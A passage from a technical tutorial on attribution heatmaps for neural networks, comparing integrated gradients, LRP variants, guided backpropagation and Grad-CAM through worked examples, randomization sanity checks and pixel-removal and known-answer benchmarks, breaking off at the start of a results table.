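One example is a model that recognises a study room with the score 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. If all three are present, the score is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5 points, because removing it removes both terms, and gives the desk and the lamp 2 points each, for a total of 9. The Shapley value divides the 2 points from the interaction equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3 + 2/3. Integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to its exponents, so it gives the same result here because all the exponents are 1.

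The 2023 paper proposes three principles for a faithful method:

- It should cover nearly all the terms of the expansion.
- It should give a term's effect only to features in that term.
- It should distribute each term completely, without counting it twice.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT meet all three. Gradient × input, ε-LRP and Grad-CAM fail the first because they use only first-order terms. The αβ rule fails the second because it lets interactions among the negative inputs affect the scores of the positive ones. Similarly, on f, α1β0 gives x1 a score of 1, which is its contribution of 3 minus the 2 that x2 and the bias subtract.

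The result for ε-LRP and gradient × input requires an expansion around the input, as in the 2021 paper. The 2023 paper expands around the baseline, which gives a different first-order term. For x² at x = 1 with baseline 0, that term is 0, but gradient × input is 2.

Deng and colleagues derive the same formula for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as for integrated gradients, but for DeepLIFT the formula covers only one layer at a time. The scores of (2, −1) and (1.5, −0.5) on g show that agreement within each layer doesn't imply agreement for the whole network. Taylor expansions also require smooth functions, so the analysis applies to ReLU networks only by analogy with smooth approximations such as softplus.

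Deng and colleagues found in their experiments that methods that met all three principles usually predicted the effects of changes to the input better and were slightly better at locating objects. They don't claim that meeting the principles makes a method ideal.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

A more serious problem with the αβ rule is that, in deep networks, α1β0 heatmaps can become almost independent of the class they are supposed to explain, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) show in *When Explanations Lie*. On VGG-16, they made heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" from the same photograph, and the two were nearly identical.

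Under α1β0, the relevance in one layer is a matrix of non-negative shares times the relevance in the layer above, so the whole backward pass is a product of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The heatmap then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its overall strength can differ. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes that difference.

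Relevance for different classes can converge within a few layers. Suppose a network has two units per layer, and each unit passes 3/4 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/4 to the other one. A class that starts with relevance (1, 0) has (0.75, 0.25) after one layer. After five layers it has about (0.516, 0.484), while a class that starts with (0, 1) has about (0.484, 0.516). After ten layers, both are within 0.0005 of (0.5, 0.5).

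If each unit instead passes 2 times its relevance to the unit directly below and −1 times its relevance to the other unit, the total is still conserved. After five layers, the scores are 122 and −121 for the first class, and −121 and 122 for the second. Negative shares keep the two classes' scores different, but they also produce the large, nearly cancelling scores that the αβ and γ rules are meant to prevent.

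Sixt and colleagues tested the effect on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They put two random sets of relevance values into a late layer, propagated both downward and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 if two patterns are proportional. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule. Even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the median similarity for α1β0 was above 0.999999. The rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it allows negative relevance.

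They also recomputed each heatmap for a randomly chosen class. The converging methods had a structural similarity very close to 1, where 1 means identical. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so their heatmaps did depend on the class.

The main exceptions to convergence were DeepLIFT and the ε rule without its stabiliser, which is gradient × input. With α = 5 and β = 4, the αβ rule converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β prevent convergence but produce noisy maps. Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation by changing DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance could no longer influence each other, and the altered version converged, as the theory predicts.

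Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it uses ordinary derivatives, which keep their negative values. Guided backpropagation has a similar weakness for a different reason. It deletes negative signals during the backward pass, so the pass isn't a simple product of matrices.

### The case for LRP after the rank-one result

LRP's users had already combined rules, partly to make heatmaps more specific to the class, and Sixt and colleagues also tested this approach. They used the ε rule without its stabiliser in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. With this combination, changing the later layers of VGG-16 changed the heatmaps, but mostly the brightness of each region. The fine detail within a region stayed the same, because convergence resumed as soon as the backward pass reached the layers that used the αβ rule.

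Combining rules helped less on ResNet-50. Its average pooling gives all 7 × 7 positions of a feature map the same signal, and a few convolutions with 3 × 3 kernels then spread the relevance across the whole map. Another proposed method subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This makes the difference between the two heatmaps visible, but the heatmaps themselves are still almost the same.

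Binder, a co-author of the original LRP paper, and colleagues interpret LRP's stability differently. They prove that under the αβ rule, the possible range of the scores doesn't depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas gradients can become very large when large weights in several layers multiply. In their view, LRP's robustness to weight size explains why its heatmaps change little when a network's weights are randomized.

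Robustness to large weights is useful when averaging heatmaps over many altered copies of an image, as is common in medical imaging. If the starting relevance is 1, every α1β0 score lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 independent copies are then enough to bring the average of any one score within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability. The guarantee is much weaker for α = 2 and β = 1, because the bound on the range quadruples with each layer and exceeds three billion for 16 layers.

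However, a limit on the size of the scores doesn't determine their pattern, so Binder and colleagues' result is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' proof. The result also doesn't show that an α1β0 heatmap reflects what the later layers do. Binder and colleagues also point to LRP's good results in faithfulness tests on convolutional networks and transformers, but concede that theory doesn't yet fully explain those results.

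Sixt and colleagues accept that the problem may not matter in every application. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features may be enough to identify the disease, and there is little evidence for a competing class. But if an image contains both a cat and a dog, a heatmap that doesn't depend on the class can't explain either label.

### Rules for attention

In a transformer, attention computes a new vector for each token as a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors, called values. The weights come from a softmax over scores of how well pairs of tokens match. Attention therefore multiplies two quantities that the network computes, the weights and the values. LSTM gates also multiply computed quantities, and LRP's standard rules don't cover such products.

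*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies the attention heads and LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's numbers, as the main reasons gradient-based explanations are unreliable. It avoids this problem with a method that, as Achtibat and colleagues describe it, stops relevance from flowing back through the softmax and the normalisation. The attention weights then act as constants, so the explanation leaves out why the model attended to one token instead of another.

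AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues' method, lets relevance flow through these operations as well. It treats each one as locally linear, which gives unit i the share

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ) × xᵢ × Rⱼ/fⱼ

where fⱼ is the operation's output j. The rules for the main parts of a transformer are:

- At the softmax, let sᵢ be the attention weight computed from score xᵢ. The derivative of sⱼ with respect to xᵢ is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) if i = j and −sᵢsⱼ otherwise. Inserting this into the formula and adding over j gives xᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ rⱼ), where rⱼ is the relevance that arrives at weight j.
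- At a product of attention weights and values, the same formula would give the full relevance to both factors and double the total. AttnLRP gives half to each.
- At a normalisation layer, the relevance passes through unchanged.

Suppose an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, and the product of 4 has a relevance of 4. AttnLRP assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, whereas the earlier method assigns all 4 to the value.

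The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance among its inputs. With scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. A bias term absorbs the remaining 0.76, because a softmax still produces positive weights when all its inputs are zero.

Halving DeepLIFT's scores also corrects the total in Ancona and colleagues' product example. The scores change from (2, 2) to (1, 1), which sum to the output of 2. Integrated gradients still divides the output differently, into 4/3 and 2/3.

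Splitting products equally also breaks implementation invariance. When all three inputs to x1 × x2 × x3 equal 2, the output is 8. If a program multiplies x1 by x2 first, an equal split gives scores of 2, 2 and 4. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, the scores are 4, 2 and 2. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 8/3 in both cases.

### Transformer results since 2024

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on vision transformers and on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and reported that it was more faithful than the alternatives. AttnLRP also scores every hidden neuron in the same backward pass, and experimenters can check those scores by changing the neurons. In one case, disabling a neuron that AttnLRP helped identify removed "Arctic" from a model's answer, and activating other neurons produced "Desert" or "Candy Store" instead. This shows that those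 neurons affect the output, but not that their scores are the right size.

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and didn't redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks between them. This is a large omission, since Achtibat and colleagues cite evidence that language models store factual knowledge in those blocks.

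*Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) identifies another gap in the existing rules, which gave no relevance to positional encoding, the information a transformer uses to locate each token. This violates conservation and hides any effect of word order. Removing one token at a time checks the scores more directly, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines where LRP disagrees with this method.

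Writing new LRP rules for each architecture takes work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of basic operations that software already records for computing gradients. It goes through the graph backward and processes an operation only after all its relevance has arrived. If an operation can't yet divide its relevance, the program records the step and completes it later. This makes LRP easier to apply to new models, but users still must choose a suitable rule for each operation.

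AttnLRP can be computed as the input times a modified gradient, so it is fast enough to run on many examples. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it to find which variables influence a transformer's forecasts. The paper averages the absolute relevance of each variable over many samples and uses the result as a proxy for the average squared derivative. The two can rank variables differently, because relevance also depends on the size of the input, as the contributions in the investment model did.

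## Testing whether a heatmap depends on the model

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network. Its output can look so much like a heatmap that a viewer mistakes the outlines for the reasons behind a prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for detecting attribution methods that behave like edge detectors.

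### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test destroys what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Compute the heatmap for one image and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and compute the heatmap for the same image and class again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
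4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

If a heatmap depends on the learned weights, randomizing them should make it less similar to the original. In a variant of this test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized a single layer, leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a heatmap depends on.

The second test breaks the link between images and labels by shuffling the training labels. The experimenter trains a new network of the same design until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can fit them only by memorizing, so it does no better than chance on new images. The experimenter then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans left the heatmaps unchanged, the heatmaps could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

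Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 stages. They ran both tests on small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores, which compares the order of the pixels from most negative to most positive
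- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each map

All four measures are close to 0 for unrelated maps. When gradient heatmaps were compared with random noise, the averages over 50 images were within 0.002 of zero.

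### What changed and what didn't

The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, but the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM heatmaps hardly changed on any network, whichever layers they randomized. For a trained network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the guided backpropagation heatmap looked almost the same after they randomized every weight. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' theorem that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image from a random convolutional network.

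Grad-CAM didn't pass on every measure. On Inception v3 its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two guided methods.

The results for integrated gradients were mixed. In the heatmap for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization, and SSIM, HOG and the absolute rank correlation all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

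Shuffling the labels had similar effects. The gradient heatmaps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps became more disconnected. Integrated gradients still showed the digit, but the scores had different signs. The guided backpropagation heatmap changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

### Why integrated gradients still looks like the input

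With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by the pixel's brightness, which stays the same however random the weights are.

The effect appears in a linear model with three pixels of brightness 2, 4 and 8, where every weight is either 1 or −1. The trained weights (1, −1, 1) give scores of (2, −4, 8), and the random weights (1, 1, −1) give (2, 4, −8). The absolute scores are 2, 4 and 8 in both cases, so their rank correlation is 1, and a heatmap of absolute values would look the same for every such model. The rank correlation of the signed scores is −1 for this pair. It averages 0 over all possible signs of the random weights, because flipping every sign reverses the order of the scores.

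Gradient × input has the same weakness, and so does ε-LRP in ReLU networks. Even the plain gradient, which doesn't multiply by the input, can trace outlines in an untrained convolutional network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter and a ReLU, then adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform area, the same pattern of units is active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and changes mainly at edges.

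In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier version of the study. They helped invent integrated gradients and so had an interest in the outcome, but their objection is easy to check. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in every network, and the shared zeros alone raise the absolute rank correlation. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers reach a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries is set to zero in both.

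When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the absolute correlation dropped sharply after they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They got almost the same value, 0.424, by multiplying the images by random numbers, so the remaining similarity comes from the input. With signed scores, the correlation over all pixels fell to 0.

The sum of the scores also fell toward zero, because completeness ties it to the original class's logit, which was no longer high in the random networks. Rescaling each map for display hides this change. Separate colours for positive and negative scores, with the total printed beside the map, would show both differences.

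### A different task gives a different result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task as well as on the attribution method. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A heatmap for a random network that responds to any bright stroke will highlight the digit, and so will a correct heatmap for a trained network. The two heatmaps can therefore be similar even if the method works.

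They designed tasks in which the maps from a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect the missing part. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only objects from one group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects in a random network, but only the espresso in the network trained on the task. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so the test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other on these tasks.

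The evidence consists of example heatmaps without similarity scores, but it does show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. The example network f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) helps to reconcile this with the earlier failures. Its guided map at (3, 1) doesn't reflect the size of the negative weight on ReLU(x2), but flipping that weight from −1 to 1 changes the map from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A test may therefore miss the dependence, because only some weight changes affect the map. The failure on ordinary ImageNet images is still the more relevant result for someone explaining an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

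### What top-down randomization leaves in place

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that an explanation should change with the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, which tends to rank poorly. They give three reasons why even a correct heatmap should keep some of its structure while the lower layers keep their trained weights.

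First, if the output of the trained lower layers doesn't depend on a pixel, random layers above them can't make the network's output depend on it. In their VGG-16 experiments, surfaces such as a lake and grass stayed irrelevant after the upper layers were randomized.

Second, a ResNet has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. The network still behaved much as before, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little.

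Third, strong activations tend to dominate even when the weights are random. A theorem by Binder and colleagues applies to two equally large groups of units whose weights into the next layer are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If one group's activations are at least ten times as strong as the other's and its total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

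These arguments weaken the case against a method whose maps change only a little when the top layers are random. They apply much less to guided backpropagation on the X-ray, where the model had no trained weights left.

Binder and colleagues also prove that comparing a heatmap with unrelated noise gives nearly the lowest possible SSIM. Noisy methods, including those based on gradients in deep networks, therefore look more sensitive to the weights than smooth ones. They conclude that the test can show only whether a heatmap depends on the weights, not how strongly.

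### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to improve the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in two ways. One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it. This raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods considerably but barely changed those of guided backpropagation. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

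Efficient MPRT compares only the trained network and a completely random one. It sorts a heatmap's scores into bins and computes the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The test's score is the relative rise in entropy after randomization. If the shares go from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, and the test's score is about 0.47.

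Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient on this measure, but entropy ignores where the scores are. A heatmap whose values all moved to different pixels would score 0, the same as one that hadn't changed. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that guided backpropagation depends more on the weights than the gradient does.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the revised tests scored higher than the original in all 16 combinations of data, network and methods, but no average score exceeded 0.74. Every attribution method's heatmaps changed to some extent when the model was randomized, so all the methods passed if the result is treated as pass or fail.

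### Results from 2026

*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the first test on 565 ImageNet photographs. It randomized every convolutional and linear layer, but kept the trained normalization layers and a few parts of the transformer ViT-B/16. The rank correlations of the absolute scores were:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
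| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.22 | not tested |
| LRP, ε rule | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| LRP, γ rule | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The higher values for integrated gradients are what the input factor would produce when the signs are missing. The paper didn't test guided backpropagation.

The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found a signed rank correlation of 0.999 for the deconvnet and 0.102 for integrated gradients. SSIM reversed the order, with 0.481 for the deconvnet and 0.584 for integrated gradients.

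In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), heatmaps from a version of Grad-CAM for transformers had a cosine similarity of 0.919 to the originals after full randomization, but a rank correlation of only 0.028. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even if their most important regions differ. For integrated gradients, the cosine similarity was 0.628 and the rank correlation 0.086.

### What a failure and a pass mean

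A heatmap that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized can't help anyone debug those weights. If it also stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled labels, it can't explain what the network learned from the data. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that such a map may still reveal something about the network's architecture. Yona and Greenfeld's examples show that failing a randomization test on one task doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights on every task.

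Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A method that generated new random noise for each network would pass almost perfectly. Gradient × input also responds to the weights, but its scores can add up to the wrong total. Sarpong and Commey therefore call both tests necessary but not sufficient.

### A short protocol

The comparison between two classes should come first, because it needs only one more heatmap and no change to the network.

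1. Choose a few dozen images and fix the baseline and preprocessing. Save the raw signed scores, before any rescaling.
2. For each image, compute heatmaps for two classes that should rely on different evidence, ideally two objects that are both in the picture. Two breeds of dog are a poor choice, because their heatmaps may be similar for good reason. If the network has only two classes, keep the signs, since evidence for one class may simply be evidence against the other.
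3. Compare the two maps side by side on the same colour scale, and compute their signed rank correlation. For guided Grad-CAM, also look at the fine detail where the two maps overlap, because the class may change only which region is bright.
4. Copy the network and randomize it from the top layer down to the first, with several random seeds. Check that the logits have changed before expecting the heatmap to change.
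5. Compare the maps by signed and absolute rank correlation, leaving out pixels that match the baseline. Also compute the overlap between the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, which would be about 10% by chance.
6. For reference, compute the same measures for an edge-filtered copy of the image and, if the method multiplies by the input, for the input times random numbers.
7. If the explanation is meant to support a claim about the training data, and retraining is affordable, repeat the comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels.
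8. Record whether the heatmap depends on the class, the weights and the labels. Don't use the size of the change to rank methods that pass.

Some failures are visible without any statistics:

- The heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" have the same outlines, or differ only in overall brightness.
- The map shows sharp edges across the whole picture, including objects that have nothing to do with the class.
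- The object is still recognizable after every layer is random. For integrated gradients, check the signs before counting this as a failure.
- The map looks different only after rescaling or a change of colours, while the order of the raw scores is the same.

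## Measuring faithfulness by removing inputs and by known answers

A randomization test can show that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, but not that it highlights the right pixels. To check the pixels, researchers either remove those with high scores and see how the output changes, or build a task in which they know beforehand what can influence the output.

### Deletion and insertion curves

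Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the usual removal test in 2018. For the deletion curve, the experimenter removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest and records the output after each step. If the top pixels matter, the output falls early, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion curve, the experimenter adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order, so a large area is good. Many researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

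The example network f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (3, 1) has only two features, and so only two possible orders. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the outputs are:

| Order | Deletion outputs | Deletion area | Insertion outputs | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 2, 1 | 1.25 |
| x2 first | 1, 2, 0 | 1.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

The areas are calculated with the trapezoidal rule, with the share of features removed or added running from 0 to 1. The order with x1 first does better on both tests. The gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all score x1 above x2, so all four get the same result. The curves depend on the order of the scores but not their size, so they can't test completeness.

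The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. Suppose the experimenter still sets x1 to 0 but replaces x2 with 3. Removing either feature now lowers the output from 1 to 0, and both orders have an area of 0.25 on both tests. The replacement value acts as a baseline, so a removal test can favour attributions that use a similar baseline, as Sturmfels and colleagues' test with blurred pixels suggested.

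### Altered images, retraining and imputation

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data. If the network's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar grey marks.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. At the last convolutional layer, the gradient and guided backpropagation gave nearly constant, grid-like maps that located objects no better than chance. Yet deleting the pixels these maps ranked highest sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues conclude that the grid pattern itself disrupted the prediction.

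Conversely, a network can stay confident after almost all of the image is removed. In a 2026 computer-vision workshop paper, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on breast ultrasound images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the deletion area was 0.917 with guided backpropagation and 0.915 with the plain gradient. Removing pixels barely changed the network's confidence, so the test gives little evidence of which pixels it used.

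Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 so that the network would be tested on the same kind of altered images it was trained on. The experimenter removes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy means the removed pixels carried information that the remaining pixels didn't supply to the new network. In their tests, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. The tests didn't include Grad-CAM or LRP.

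ROAR can give a faithful heatmap a bad score because the retrained network may rely on different evidence from the original. Suppose a mark in the corner and the shape of the object both reveal the class, and the original network uses only the mark. A faithful heatmap highlights the mark. After the mark is removed, the retrained network learns the shape instead and accuracy stays high, so the heatmap scores badly. ROAR measures how much information about the label is found only in the removed pixels, which may not match what the original network used.

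The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, the hole has the shape of a 7, and the new network can use that shape to classify the image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed in 2022 that this strongly affects the results of removal tests. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. In one dimension and without the noise, a row with the values 2, missing, missing, 8 becomes 2, 4, 6, 8. ROAD needs no retraining, and it made different versions of the removal test agree more often.

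Imputation works best for small gaps. Filling a region the size of a dog's head produces a smooth blur, which photographs rarely contain. But if the missing pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, imputation restores them almost perfectly, so removing them has no effect even if the network depends on them.

### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid removing inputs by designing them so that the relevant part is known. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids with questions such as "What colour is the small cube?" The heatmap should highlight the cube because the answer depends on it. One measure is the share of positive relevance that falls on the object. Another selects as many top-scoring pixels as the object has and calculates the share that lie on it. In an early version of the benchmark, Osman, Arras and Samek (2020) found that LRP did best, followed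 by integrated gradients and then gradient × input. Samek is one of LRP's inventors. The benchmark also determines the relevant object from the question, not from what the network used. A network could reasonably look at the other solids to rule them out, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, tests explanations by removing known parts from images of artificial birds. Each bird has five parts, such as a beak and a tail, and the software can render the same bird with any of them missing. The experimenter can then compare a part's score with the change in the model's output when that part is removed. The training data also include birds with missing parts, which largely solves the problem of testing the model on unfamiliar images. However, the test covers only whole parts of cartoon birds, and a good result may not carry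 over to photographs.

In the grid pointing game, the experimenter joins four real photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explains one of the four classes. The score is the positive attribution inside the correct image divided by the positive attribution in the whole grid, so chance is 0.25. A faithful map can score below 1, because an ordinary classifier may find some evidence for "dog" in the photograph of a cat.

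Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) removed this ambiguity by giving each image in the grid its own separate classifier. The output for one image then can't depend on the other three, and any attribution there is an error. The definitions of the methods are enough to predict what happens. Suppose the last layer has a single feature map with an activation of 2 in each of the four images, and only the top left image is connected to the output, with a weight of 1:

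| Method at the last layer | Top left | Each of the other three | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ε-LRP | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the credit evenly over the four images, so it scores no better than chance. The same fault made it highlight the part of the image hidden from Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network. Guided backpropagation gets a perfect score even though it deletes negative evidence inside the correct image, because the test can't detect that deletion.

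Rao and colleagues also insisted on comparing methods at the same layer. Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and the other methods at the pixels, so a difference between the maps may come from the layer rather than the method.

### Grid results on ResNet-18

Anani and colleagues followed this advice and computed twelve methods at both layers. They also wanted results that small changes to the image couldn't overturn. For each image they made 100 noisy copies and marked the top K% of pixels in each heatmap. A pixel counts as certified if it stays in the same group, top or bottom, with a probability above 75%. The guarantee then covers any change to the image of size up to

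R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The certified grid score is the share of certified top pixels that lie in the correct image.

The ranking depended on the layer and on K. At the pixels, with K at 50%, the plain gradient had the highest certified grid score of the backpropagation methods, followed by gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. Guided backpropagation came last, and Grad-CAM did worse than chance. With K at 10%, LRP's score was nearly perfect. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods, and integrated gradients located the images well. The gradient and guided backpropagation dropped to chance level there.

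The gradient and integrated gradients scored high at the pixels, but almost none of their pixels were certified, because their maps changed too much with the noise. If only five pixels are certified and all are in the correct image, the certified score is a perfect 1. Far more of LRP's pixels were certified, and Anani and colleagues rate LRP and RISE, which averages randomly masked copies of the image, as the best compromise overall.

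Their pixel-deletion test supports this ranking, since LRP and RISE caused the steepest early drop in confidence and Grad-CAM the smallest. All these results come from 100 images that the networks classified with high confidence.

"LRP" here combines the ε rule with ε = 0.25 in the fully connected layer, the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers and a special rule for the first layer. Sixt and colleagues found that the α1β0 rule makes the fine detail of a heatmap independent of the class. The grid test wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only which of the four images the relevance falls on.

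### Removing pixels or removing patches

LATEC, a large 2024 comparison by Klein and colleagues, tested 17 attribution methods with 20 measures and found that the measures often ranked the methods differently. Expected gradients, which earlier comparisons had left out, performed best overall.

Data from *Playing the network backward* help explain such conflicts, because the paper ran two removal tests on the same heatmaps of 565 ImageNet photographs. One test replaces about 1% of the pixels at a time with the image's mean and averages the class's logit over the first fifth of the removal. The other removes square patches of 39 × 39 pixels until nothing is left and averages the logit over the whole process. Lower values are better:

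| Method | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, patches | ViT-B/16, pixels | ViT-B/16, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.96 | 6.47 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 11.89 | 6.44 | 5.82 | 4.95 | 7.93 | 5.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 5.64 | 6.15 | 4.34 | not tested | not tested |
| LRP, ε rule | 8.17 | 5.49 | 4.91 | 4.28 | 6.76 | 4.89 |
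| LRP, γ rule | 7.89 | 5.08 | 4.43 | 3.93 | 6.40 | 4.60 |

Grad-CAM is the worst of the five methods when the test removes single pixels, but it clearly beats integrated gradients when the test removes patches. Its maps are too coarse to show which pixel in a region matters most, but choosing patches doesn't require that precision.

Integrated gradients barely improves on the plain gradient on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and is worse on VGG-16 when the test removes pixels. Two features of the set-up may have hurt it. The baseline was black while the test replaced pixels with the mean, and Kim and colleagues' Spectral IG experiment showed that an average-colour baseline can raise a straight path's scores considerably. The test also ranked pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, so it removed pixels that strongly lower the logit as early as those that strongly raise it. Removing pixels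 that lower the logit pushes it up.

LRP leads in every column, but it also had more room for tuning. The experimenters chose each method's settings on 50 separate images. On the two convolutional networks, LRP's γ rule had 30 candidate settings, whereas integrated gradients had four, which differed only in the number of steps. When the experimenters chose the γ rule's settings for locating objects instead of for removal tests, its pixel result on VGG-16 worsened from 7.89 to 10.07. This change is more than twice the gap between the gradient and integrated gradients, although 10.07 is still better than either method's result.

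### A benchmark with two winners

Kowsar and colleagues compared eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, counting only correctly classified images. Their networks were ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and the image half of CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these areas for ImageNet, with insertion first and deletion second:

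| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
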